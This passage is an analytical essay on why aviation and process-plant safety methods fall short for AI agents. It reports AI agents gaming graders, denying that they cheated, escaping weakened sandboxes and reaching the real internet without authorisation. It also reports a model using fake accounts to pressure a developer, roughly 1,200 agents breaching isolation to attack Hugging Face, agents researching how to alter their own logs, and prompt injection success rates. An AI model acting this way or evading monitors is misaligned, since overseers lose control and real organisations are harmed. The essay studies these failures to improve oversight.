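McDermid and colleagues note that in upstream tests, attempts to talk models out of their safety rules were succeeding tens of percent of the time, while traditional engineers may aim for one unsafe failure in a million hours. They add that whether such a result is unacceptable depends on how the model is used. A model that anyone can talk into breaking its rules is a much more serious problem if it can move money than if it can only suggest recipes.

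A company would probably find it hard to approve a general-purpose model once and leave the context to each customer. Carmakers have tried something similar under the standard for electronic systems in cars, which allows engineers to assess a component before they know where it will go. McDermid and colleagues have found this difficult even for an electric motor. A car might have one motor for each front wheel and one on the rear axle, or motors at the rear only, and covering every arrangement takes more work than analysing one real car. A general-purpose model has far more possible uses than a motor.

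Downstream analysis of an agent is possible for a single task, such as the refund request that OpenAI's dot sends when a television drops in price. Process engineers look for hazards with a list of prompts: "omission", "commission", "too much" and "other than". For the refund, "omission" means that the dot never sends the request, and "commission" that it sends one the user didn't want. "Too much" means that it asks for too large a refund, and "other than" that it writes to the wrong shop. A competent engineer could probably finish this analysis in an afternoon and write a requirement for each hazard. But OpenAI sells the dot for tasks it hasn't listed, and each would need a new analysis. McDermid and colleagues think that people can't do this work by hand at that scale, and suggest that AI might help.

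Without a list of tasks, the model's maker also can't easily decide how strict verification should be. DO-178C sets the level of rigor by the worst effect a failure could have. Relins and Birks point out that summarizing an incident report looks like clerical work, but a supervisor may use the summary to decide whether someone vulnerable needs protection. The stakes depend on how the output is used, which the maker can't know. If an agent can reach someone's email, files and bank account, its worst failure is bad on almost any task, so the maker would have to treat every task as Level A or guess the right level.

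### What testing can show

AI companies test their models heavily, and a short calculation shows whether enough testing could make up for the missing specification.

Let *p* be the chance that a system fails any one test. The chance that it passes *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. This is about 5% when *np* equals 3. So if a system passes *n* tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*, because a system with a higher rate would pass them all less than 5% of the time. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but the tests can't rule out any rate below the bound. A single failure in the *n* tests raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*.

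An aircraft maker would need three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 342,000 years, to show a failure rate of one in a billion per hour. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need 342 years. The same rule gives the 11 million flights that airlines would have to complete to prove solo cruising safe.

Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They set a stricter target, one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, and calculated how long testers would have to wait on average to see a single failure. The wait was more than a million years with one computer on test, and 114 years with 10,000. Fixing bugs during testing didn't help enough. Using data from six programs that became more reliable with each repair, they assumed that the trend would continue. Finding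 just the last bug that had to be removed to meet the target would still have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a program has run for *t* hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it runs for another *s* hours without failing is *t*/(*t* + *s*). It therefore has an even chance of lasting another *t* hours. After a thousand hours of testing, nearly all the evidence needed to expect a billion hours without failure has to come from other sources. Aviation has never relied on testing alone, and gets this evidence from simple designs, backup systems, small changes to trusted models and the tracing of requirements.

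The same rule applies to an agent, with tasks in place of hours. An agent that completes 3,000 test tasks without a failure may still fail as often as once in 1,000 tasks. If customers give it a million tasks a day, it could fail 1,000 times a day. To lower that limit to one failure a day, the company would need three million test tasks without a failure.

Running three million tests of an agent is much more realistic than flying three billion hours. Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that act rarely and that engineers can test quickly. If a program receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing that would otherwise take a million years takes 16 months. Agents take longer to test, but a company can run thousands of copies at once, so the main limit is money.

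A widely used agent also accumulates running time quickly. Littlewood and Strigini cite another study's data on some large systems, in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A million copies running at once accumulate 5,000 years in about two days. Rare failures of a popular agent will therefore show up soon after release, but users will be the ones who find them.

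Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back after 20 years in which computers had become far faster. Engineers could by then simulate very long tests, and the main doubt was whether the test set-up was sound and whatever marked the answers could be trusted. This problem is worse for an agent, because its answers are often hard to mark. If the marker misses half of all failures at random, the bound on the failure rate only doubles, but if it always misses one kind of failure, no number of tests will reveal that kind.

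The 3/*n* rule also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Three thousand versions of one booking task provide much less evidence than 3,000 different tasks. Littlewood and Strigini warned that reliability measured in one setting cannot be used to predict reliability in another. Testers can use an autopilot's operating domain to decide which conditions to sample, but an agent's users keep giving it new kinds of task, so even a representative sample of last month's tasks may not predict how reliable the agent will be next month.

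Verification also holds only while the system stays the same, and AI agents change. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a repair can add a new fault, with no limit to how much worse it may be than the old one. The only way they saw to become confident in a repair was to run the program for a long time afterwards without trouble. When an aircraft maker changes a design, the FAA expects it at least to check whether the old safety analysis still holds, and engineers can use the trace from requirement to code to find what to check. Retraining a model can alter any of its behaviour, and engineers have no such trace to show them what to recheck.

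The cautious value of *n* after an update is therefore zero. OpenAI changed the models behind dots within three months of launch. A company should rerun all its tests on each new version, but tests that developers have already used to improve the model are no longer a fair sample.

### When the model recognises the test

An autopilot on a test bench handles simulated sensor readings exactly as it would handle real ones. Recent AI models may behave differently in a test than in real use, because they show *evaluation awareness*, meaning they recognise that they may be under test.

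AI models now commonly consider whether they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, a model from the AI company Anthropic. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its makers intend (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, December 2026).

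More tests don't solve this problem. If the same share held over 3,000 clean tests, only 120 would show what the model does when the idea of a test doesn't come up, and 120 clean results are compatible with a failure rate of 1 in 40.

The model may still behave the same when it thinks nobody is testing it. It may also suspect a test just as often during real work, in which case the tests would be fair. But the 3/*n* rule applies only if the tests resemble real use, and here testers have a specific reason to doubt that they do. They can make the tests more realistic, for instance by building them from records of real work, or check a sample of what the agent does for customers. Checking the work for customers is more convincing, but it can happen only after release.

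### Reading the model instead of testing it

Aircraft engineers read a system's design and code where tests fall short, but an AI model has no equivalent code to read. Training produces weights, the numbers that determine the model's output, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them. No programmer wrote any of them to meet a requirement, so an inspector can't trace a weight back to a purpose. John Rushby, a computer scientist who studies certification, warned in *Certification Opportunities for IMA* against treating a learning system as just another way to write software and then applying DO-178B to it. EASA has begun to write separate rules for machine learning.

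Researchers can find some meaningful patterns inside models, but Relins and Birks consider this work too costly and too experimental to serve as a check before release. Most customers couldn't use it anyway, because they reach the model over the internet and have no access to its weights.

In practice, people read the reasoning that many models now write out before they answer or act, and they or another program can check it for signs of trouble. McDermid and colleagues describe how OpenAI's testers read the reasoning of an early model of this kind and found cases of "reward hacking", in which a model scores well by exploiting a flaw in the task.

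A model's visible reasoning isn't a reliable record of how it reached its answer. Relins and Birks cite experiments from 2023 in which models gave orderly explanations that often left out what had determined the answer, and later work that found the same in ordinary use. Visible reasoning is therefore better evidence of a problem than of the absence of one. A reader learns much more from a model writing that it will fake a result than from reasoning that looks fine.

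Even reading a model's visible reasoning is becoming a weaker check. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without any visible reasoning, and are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when testers ask them to. Its researchers also told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes (closed-off test environments). Recent models more often got past a monitor that was given only their actions. The institute concluded that no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning.

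Wang and colleagues' OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), gives a reason to expect more of this. They found that models' ability to reason without writing anything down closely tracked improvements in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. If that holds, companies can't easily keep the reasoning visible while they improve everything else, and the most capable agents will be the hardest to check by reading what they write.

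### How much the older method proves

Defenders of AI agents can fairly reply that aviation's method is weaker than it looks. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In each case, software that met its requirements pushed the nose down because of one faulty sensor.

DO-178C would not have caught an error of that kind, because it takes the system's requirements as given. Holloway and Graydon list this among the guidelines' assumptions, along with a separate safety process that identifies the hazards. They also looked for reasons why meeting the objectives should be enough to make software safe, and often found none in the text. In several places they could only write that meeting the objectives was sufficient because the guidelines treated it as sufficient.

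In *Scientific Certification*, Rushby summed up the attitude behind such standards as "we'll show how hard we've tried". Littlewood and Strigini similarly complained in 2011 that, after two decades, nobody was collecting figures on how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false.

It would be unfair to demand that an AI company prove a failure rate of one in a billion. No maker of aircraft software has done so, and the target that Littlewood and Strigini quoted excluded software faults. Airliners do have a long service record, built up with designs that changed slowly. An autopilot's specification also helps most after a failure, because investigators can find the mistaken requirement and the maker can correct it on every aircraft of the type. When an agent does harm, there may be no mistaken requirement to find. The company can retrain the model on similar cases,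 but it can't be sure which other cases the correction will cover.

Aviation also relies on the pilot, a component that nobody can specify. The FAA does not consider it feasible to quantify pilot error, and instead asks whether a crew could reasonably be expected to notice a problem and deal with it in time. I think it would be of limited help to treat an agent as crew and license it, rather than certify it as equipment, because examiners know a great deal about how people fail but very little about how models do.

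### The specifications that AI companies write

AI companies publish documents that look like specifications. OpenAI has its Model Spec, and Anthropic has what it calls a constitution, a statement of how its Claude models should act and why. McDermid and colleagues describe the 2024 Model Spec, which contained broad objectives such as benefiting humanity, rules such as protecting people's privacy, and default behaviours.

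A tester can check some parts of a document that specifies how an AI model should behave, for example by asking the model for a stranger's home address a thousand times and counting the refusals. Other parts leave so much to judgement that two careful reviewers could disagree about whether an answer complied, whereas they would agree about whether an aircraft had stayed above a minimum altitude.

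OpenAI has since moved further in this direction. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), the company reorganised the document around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and honesty. It dropped much of the detailed guidance on style but kept some firm boundaries. OpenAI made the changes because, it said, more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. That is sensible for a system that people will use for tasks the document doesn't list, but it makes it harder to check whether a model follows the document.

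The document is also less closely connected to the product than an autopilot's requirements are. A programmer writes code to meet each requirement, whereas an AI company trains a model towards its document and then looks at how the model behaves. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

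Some training does carry over. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained an older Claude model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. When they trained directly on cases like those in the test, scores on that test improved but results on separate audits did not. A company that reports a good score on a test of its own specification should therefore also report whether it trained on questions like those in the test.

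### Giving the agent a job that someone can specify

Some of the method used to specify and verify autopilots works for an AI agent if a company narrows the agent's job. Programming is the best example. Suppose an agent has to write a function that sorts a list of payments by date. An engineer can state exactly what a correct result is, then run tests or, for some programs, have a proof checker confirm that the code always meets that specification. With a proof checker, nobody needs to know how the agent works or whether it recognised a test, because the checker rejects faulty code whoever wrote it.

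How much a check can establish depends on how much of what matters it covers. Relins and Birks cite a 2025 study in which Rein gave models programming tasks with automatic tests and found that code that passed was often unfit for use. Proofs have a related limit, because they apply to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, as Littlewood and Strigini noted, and that description may omit something that matters in the real world.

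Relins and Birks treat any product built on a general-purpose model as a general-purpose system, however narrow its advertised task, and they prefer a purpose-built tool wherever one is possible. They are right about a police tool that only summarises witness statements, since the task is narrow but nobody can fully check the summary. They seem to go too far when a check covers everything that matters about the output, because the model's generality then makes little difference to whether the output is right.

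McDermid and colleagues suggest a way to combine the two. They start from the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. AI companies have started to write safety cases too, and outsiders have reviewed one from Google DeepMind. McDermid and colleagues would build the case in layers, with one argument about the general model, another about the model adapted for a particular purpose, and another about the whole system around it, including backups and human oversight. A customer could then reuse the maker's evidence about the model but would have to supply the rest.

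Checking an agent's output also leaves its other actions unchecked. An agent that writes a correct sorting function may have deleted a database or sent private data to an outside service while it worked, and the tests on the function would still pass.

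## Do AI agents fail like faulty machines or like opponents?

Engineers protect process plants with several safeguards, none of which has to be nearly perfect, because an accident happens only if all of them fail. They estimate the chance of that by multiplying the safeguards' failure rates. Companies that deploy AI agents are similarly combining a model trained to behave well, limits on what it can reach, a program that monitors it, and sometimes a person. Multiplying the failure rates works if these safeguards fail independently, as machine parts mostly do, but not if an agent acts like an opponent and looks for a situation where all of them are weak at once.

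### How safeguards multiply

Suppose that an upset which could cause an explosion happens at a plant once in ten years. The operator misses it 1 time in 10. The shutdown system then fails to act 1 time in 100, and the relief valve behind it also fails 1 time in 100. The accident rate is

0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001 per year

or one accident in a million years. Nobody could test a whole plant to that standard. But by the 3/*n* rule, 300 clean tests of the valve are enough to support its figure of 1 in 100, and the same goes for the shutdown system. Layers let engineers reach a rate they could never measure by multiplying rates they can.

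This works only if the safeguards fail independently. In a *common-cause failure*, several fail together for the same reason. For example, managers might change the process so that pressure rises faster than the operator, the shutdown system or the valve can handle. If a shared cause defeats all three safeguards in 1% of upsets, the accident rate is about 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 per year, or one in a thousand years. That is a thousand times the rate from independent failures, and a relief valve ten times as reliable would barely reduce it. Engineers would have to limit the shared cause to one upset in 100,000 for it to cause as few accidents as independent failures do.

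In faulty machines, the shared cause arises by chance, so the 1% is a frequency that engineers can estimate from past incidents and reduce, for instance by buying the two sets of sensors from different makers. An opponent looks for the shared cause and can also make the upset happen at the same moment. The accident rate then depends on how often somebody tries and how skilled they are. If a capable attacker tries once in ten years and succeeds one time in three, the plant has an accident about every 30 years, regardless of how well the valve did in its tests.

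### Attacks on markets and plants

Automated trading systems have always faced opponents, and industrial plants have faced them for at least 15 years, although people who think AI agents are a new kind of problem sometimes say that the older systems had none.

Traders who *spoof* a market place orders they intend to cancel before anyone can accept them, so that other traders, many of them algorithms, see demand that isn't there. The US Congress explicitly banned the practice in 2010. In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded E-mini futures from London, and accused him of contributing to the Flash Crash with large orders he never meant to execute. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016. Economists still disagree about how much his orders contributed to the crash. Regulators had records of every trade, but their staff report on the crash did not identify him.

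Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010, damaged many of the centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz by changing their speed. Meanwhile, it kept the operators from noticing by showing them recordings of normal readings. The security analyst Ralph Langner found in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) that an earlier version had attacked the system that protected the centrifuges from excess pressure.

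In 2017 attackers used software now known as Triton to break into the safety controllers that formed a separate shutdown system at a Saudi petrochemical plant. Each controller had three processors that checked one another, which protects well against a broken processor but much less well against someone who can load the same program onto all three. Luckily, a check between the processors failed during the attack and the controllers shut the process down safely, according to the security firm FireEye. E&E News reported in 2019 that the plant had already had one such shutdown two months earlier, which engineers had attributed to a mechanical fault.

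The older industries do have experience with opponents, and some of it is discouraging. But in all of these cases the opponents were people, and the machines did what the people controlling them had told them to do. Even the Volkswagen diesels that detected emissions tests and cut their pollution only during them were running code that engineers had deliberately written. Companies could respond by keeping hostile people away from the machines and prosecuting those they caught. Plant operators have never had to consider whether a shutdown system might work against them for reasons of its own. If AI agents do something like that, the three industries offer no precedent.

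### Outsiders who write to the agent

An attacker has to get into an industrial plant's systems before attacking it, but can reach an AI agent through the text it reads as part of its job. In an *indirect prompt injection*, the attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or document, and an agent that reads it may follow them as if they came from its user.

Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models, runs public contests to collect attacks of this kind, along with direct attempts to persuade models to break their rules. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives figures for one contest in November 2026, in which about 4,500 people made 5.7 million attempts and 2.8% of the attempts worked. The success rate ranged from 11.4% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL to 0.3% against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra.

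A safeguard that fails 0.3% of the time can leave more risk than the relief valve, which failed 1% of the time, because an attacker can try again at once. The valve is needed only when the operator and the shutdown system have both failed, which in the example happens about once in 10,000 years. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 1,000 of them would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. Real attackers learn from each failure, so their chance is higher. A company can block an account that has made a dozen hostile attempts, but this is harder when the attacks arrive in web pages that anyone can publish.

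Attacks on an agent and the agent's own conduct are separate problems, and a customer who checks for only one will learn little about the other. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reported that Google's newest Gemini models were among the best at resisting hidden instructions in Gray Swan's tests. The same models cheated on their tasks more often than OpenAI's did.

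### Agents that cheat

In early December 2026, Gray Swan launched a test that gives agents ordinary tasks and counts the runs in which they cheat. Cheating, as Faisal describes it, includes tampering with whatever scores the work, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. The test has 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
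|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These figures have large margins of error. Faisal puts Claude Opus 5.5 between 1.2% and 7.8%, so the order near the top could easily change, but the gap between top and bottom is far too large to be chance. Google has models at both 8.0% and 62.8%, which suggests that cheating depends a good deal on how a company builds and trains each model.

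In Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions, so a low cheating rate may not carry over to harder work. Thaman suggests that training suppresses cheating only when the model can find an honest solution. In the same study, simple repairs to the test environment reduced cheating by 87.7% without making the agents less successful.

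Cheating agents resemble opponents in that their failures cluster where checks are weakest, whereas a corroded valve has no tendency to fail there. This can happen even if the agent has no goal of causing harm. When a check stands between an agent and a finished task, an agent that searches for ways to finish will sometimes find a way past the check.

One of Gray Swan's examples looks more like carelessness. An agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was using, and finished without reporting it. The difference matters for prevention, because clearer instructions might stop a careless agent but would do less to stop one that already knows the rule and breaks it.

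There is evidence for both. Thaman found that the model wrote an explicit rationale in 72% of cheating episodes, and takes this to suggest that models often regard the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of catastrophe from advanced AI, interprets the evidence less charitably. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), its report, notes that agents reason explicitly about fooling the grader, and sometimes ignore an instruction not to cheat even while referring to it. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported that all five models in a UK AI Security Institute test cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

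An agent that writes its plan where a monitor can read it isn't trying hard to hide, so the 72% counts against the idea of a secret opponent. The denials are more worrying. They might be deliberate lies, or the models might be giving the answer a well-behaved assistant would give, without having an accurate account of what they had done. Either way, a supervisor can't rely on asking the agent what it did.

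### Agents that leave the sandbox

Anthropic has measured something closer to disobedience. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes and put something helpful, such as a file or a password, just outside each one. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, in tests covering more than 1,700 scenarios, the newest models, including Mythos 5.2, reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios. They used what they found in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allowed in only 0.6% to 1.6% of scenarios, compared with 25.8% for Mythos 5, an earlier model.

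A separate Anthropic test with more than 1,800 scenarios shows a similar improvement. Mythos 5 used material from outside the sandbox 39% of the time, and Mythos 5.2 did so 3.1% of the time. Anthropic cautions that these rates describe behaviour under temptation and do not measure how often agents escape in real use.

Changes to the wording gave the most informative result about intent. When the researchers removed deadlines and warnings about the consequences of failure, the share of scenarios in which a model reached outside changed by at most 6 percentage points. When they removed text that gave the model broad authority over its machine or told it to search thoroughly, the share fell by 23 to 26 points in five of the six models. Naming the sandbox and listing six plain rules made every model at least 68% less likely to reach outside.

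This looks much more like an employee misjudging what the job allows than an opponent probing for weaknesses in its controls. A determined opponent would not stop because somebody explained the rules, but it might well stop if it thought it was being watched, and Mythos 5.2 often suspects that it is being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema complains that Anthropic has not said how much this suspicion changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disagree about whether newer models behave better because of training or because they recognise tests.

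Agents have also harmed real organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other companies' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. A model relying on its instructions would treat the targets as part of the exercise. An autopilot that dives because of a false altitude reading fails in much the same way. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious, so such incidents seem to have been rare.

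A false belief explains less of what happened in the UK tests of Mythos 5. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access for an exercise on a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In one run, according to XenoSpectrum, it used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to approve malicious code.

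The closest case to organised opposition took place at OpenAI in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes what three outside researchers found during a six-day investigation at the company. Roughly 1,200 agents taking a cybersecurity test were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

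METR found a very large effort by the agents here to score well, and no campaign against humanity. Yet some agents did more than cheat separately: they put their own tasks at risk by taking part in experiments to gain information for the group. The calculation of how much protection the layers gave also went wrong in a way that a plant engineer would recognise. OpenAI had, in effect, one isolation barrier, and any of 1,200 agents could find the hole in it. Once some of them had found it, the barrier was of no use against the others.

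Some of the agents also researched ways to alter the records of their own actions, because they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they reached the answer. Investigators of the Flash Crash and Milford Haven could assume that the trading software and the valves had not edited the logs, but investigators of agents need records that the agents can't alter.

Each of these episodes can be traced to a task that an agent was trying to finish. They don't show that any model has a lasting aim of its own that it hides from its overseers, but they can't rule it out, because a model that hid such an aim successfully would leave little evidence in tests of this kind. They do show that agents look for gaps and can pass on the gaps they find, which is enough to make the multiplication unreliable.

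### Mistakes that copies share

Safeguards can also fail together when nobody is looking for weaknesses in them. Engineers once hoped to protect against software errors by having separate teams write versions of the same program and using the majority result. If the versions failed rarely and independently, they would almost never fail together.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the hope that separately written programs would fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities, working separately from the same specification, wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple missile-defence problem. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million inputs, and even the worst failed on only about 1% of them. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected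 from their individual failure rates if the failures had been independent. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and different people made mistakes in the same places.

Language models have more in common than those students did, because they train on much of the same text and companies often build them in similar ways. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them on different designs.

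Shared errors are a problem for anyone who uses one model to check another. The standard remedy for common-cause failure is to buy the second safeguard from a different supplier, but this seems to add less independence with the best models than with pressure sensors. Suppose an agent does something harmful in 1 task in 100, and a monitoring model misses 1 harmful action in 10. If the misses are independent, 1 task in 1,000 ends in undetected harm. If the monitor shares the agent's blind spots and misses half of these actions, the rate is 1 in 200. A company would have to measure the overlap for its own agent and monitor, because answering multiple-choice questions is different from spotting misconduct. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts is vulnerable to shared blind spots, since it relied on Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged.

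Agents can also acquire the same fault from one another after release. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and more than 20,000 agents. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the record was empty, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

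Most agents copied a cheat even when the record labelled it as rejected, and 34% still cheated after an AI reviewer had turned one down. Even on a fresh problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen nothing. Valves in a plant don't fail by copying one another, and publishing an account of one valve's failure makes the others safer. With agents, Vaid's results suggest that a company should instead remove the account from anywhere other agents might read it.

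### Treating the agent as an employee

Companies already employ people who have access to valuable systems and may make mistakes, sell secrets or steal. In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, proposed supervising AI agents as companies supervise these employees, according to The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*. He argued that companies should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might err or be compromised, and that an authorised person should always be able to stop it mid-task.

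The proposal's advantage is that nobody has to settle what the model intends before taking precautions. A bank limits what its clerks can do without first deciding which of them are dishonest. But the comparison can also lead to a much stronger conclusion, that oversight which has worked on employees will work on models. Google DeepMind relied on something close to this in a safety case it published in 2025.

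DeepMind's researchers argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers don't share. They reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company. To cause severe harm under similar oversight, a model would therefore need to be as stealthy as the best humans and have a basic understanding of its own situation. Gemini did poorly on tests of both.

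Six outside reviewers examined this argument for about a day a week over three months. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues call the comparison with employees an intuitive analogy for which DeepMind gave little evidence. The comparison holds only if ordinary oversight has prevented severe harm by employees, companies watch agents at least as closely as they watch people, and agents are enough like people in the ways that matter to a supervisor.

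Against the first, the reviewers cite Knight Capital and the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a security company's faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In both cases, people with privileged access made a change without any stealth, and the normal controls let it through. Both examples have weaknesses. The reviewers define severe harm as losses above $1 billion, and Knight Capital lost less than half that. The CrowdStrike outage easily exceeded the threshold, but it was an accident, and DeepMind's argument was mainly about deliberate sabotage. The outage still counts against the safety case's main claim, which was that the model could not cause severe harm "even if it was misaligned", with no exception for accidents.

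The reviewers are more convincing about the differences between agents and people. Agents act faster than employees and produce more work than anyone can review. They may be so good at one narrow thing, such as writing code, that the person checking their work can't follow it. Many copies run on the same weights, so one flaw may show up in all of them at once. Each copy might have only the access its job needs, while the copies together can reach almost everything on the network. DeepMind had already listed several of these problems but not answered them.

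Like a supervised employee, an AI agent can also influence its supervisor. In DeepMind's own tests, models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without being detected. Agents could also shape the oversight of other agents by helping to write the monitors and logging systems later used on them.

These differences affect some of the precautions that companies take with insiders. A bank may require two people to sign for a large payment, because two people are unlikely to be corrupt, or mistaken, at the same time. Two copies of one model provide much less protection, partly for the reasons that Knight and Leveson found. Employees also hold back because they could lose their jobs or go to prison, and no one has an equivalent threat for an agent. Restricting access doesn't depend on the insider's character, so it should carry over to agents better. Nadella's power to stop a task is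 useful only if somebody notices the problem in time, and Knight Capital's staff had 45 minutes to do so.

### When every part works and control still fails

Safety engineers have a good reply to much of this. Some time ago they stopped attributing accidents only to broken parts. Leveson, whose experiment had shown the limits of assuming that failures are independent, later developed STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). It treats safety as keeping a system within set constraints and an accident as a loss of control, which can happen while every part works as designed. In the Flash Crash, for example, the selling program followed its owner's instructions exactly, but trading volume no longer indicated what the owner had assumed.

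Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to AI in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. STPA, the analysis method that goes with STAMP, has four steps. Engineers first list the losses they want to prevent and the system states that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands to what, and what information comes back. Next, they look for cases where giving a command, omitting it or giving it at the wrong time would be unsafe. Finally, they work out how each case could arise by examining the controller, the devices that carry out its commands, the process itself and the sensors that report back.

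Anthropic's four incidents fit this scheme well. A controller acts on its *process model*, its picture of the system it controls, and Claude's picture was wrong because people had told it that it couldn't reach the internet. An analyst working through the loop would ask what happens if the agent believes it is in a simulation and isn't. Answering that requires no theory of the agent's motives, and it leads to a practical rule that testers should check the connection before the test starts instead of relying on the instructions. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues note that the method applies to security as well as safety. A false reading misleads the controller whether a sensor broke or an attacker replaced it.

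The reply therefore answers the claim that safety engineering deals only with broken parts, but it is less successful with agents that search for gaps. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues say their framework does not attempt to address alignment, the problem of whether a model has the aims its makers intended. They analysed a simple arrangement with a single controller, whereas the incident at OpenAI involved 1,200 agents. They left systems with several AI agents, and systems that improve themselves, for later work.

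STPA also produces a list of ways to lose control but doesn't estimate how likely each one is. For a plant, engineers can add failure rates from maintenance records. For an agent that might falsify what its overseers see, the analysis would correctly identify the feedback channel as the critical point and lead to a requirement that the agent be unable to alter it. Engineers would still have to build such a channel and show that it withstands an agent that may be better than they are at finding software vulnerabilities.

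## What takes the place of physical limits when an agent works in software?

People can use a controller they don't fully trust if even its worst decision does little harm. An envelope makes this possible because its limits hold whatever the controller decides, so nobody has to prove that the decisions are good or work out what the controller is aiming for. Such limits would be very useful for AI agents, which companies can't verify the way they verify autopilots and which sometimes look for gaps in their safeguards.

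Most envelopes in aircraft and chemical plants are defined by physical quantities such as speed, height and pressure. An agent that edits databases and sends emails has no such quantities to measure, so companies have to build its limits in software. How well these limits work depends on the agent's task.

### Limits that need no trust

A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when it meets the air at too steep an angle. On the Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, the pilot's stick sends a request to computers. If the pilot pulls the stick all the way back, the computers raise the nose only to an angle short of the stall and hold it there. This feature, called flight envelope protection, works the same way whether the pilot is calm or panicking, because the computers compare the angle with a limit and have no input for why the pilot pulled.

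A trip is a plant's separate shutdown system, which acts on a sensor reading, for example by cutting off the feed or the heat. A relief valve is simpler. A spring holds it shut until the pressure overcomes the spring, so a valve set to 10 bar opens at 10 bar whether the cause is a fire, a blockage or an operator's mistake.

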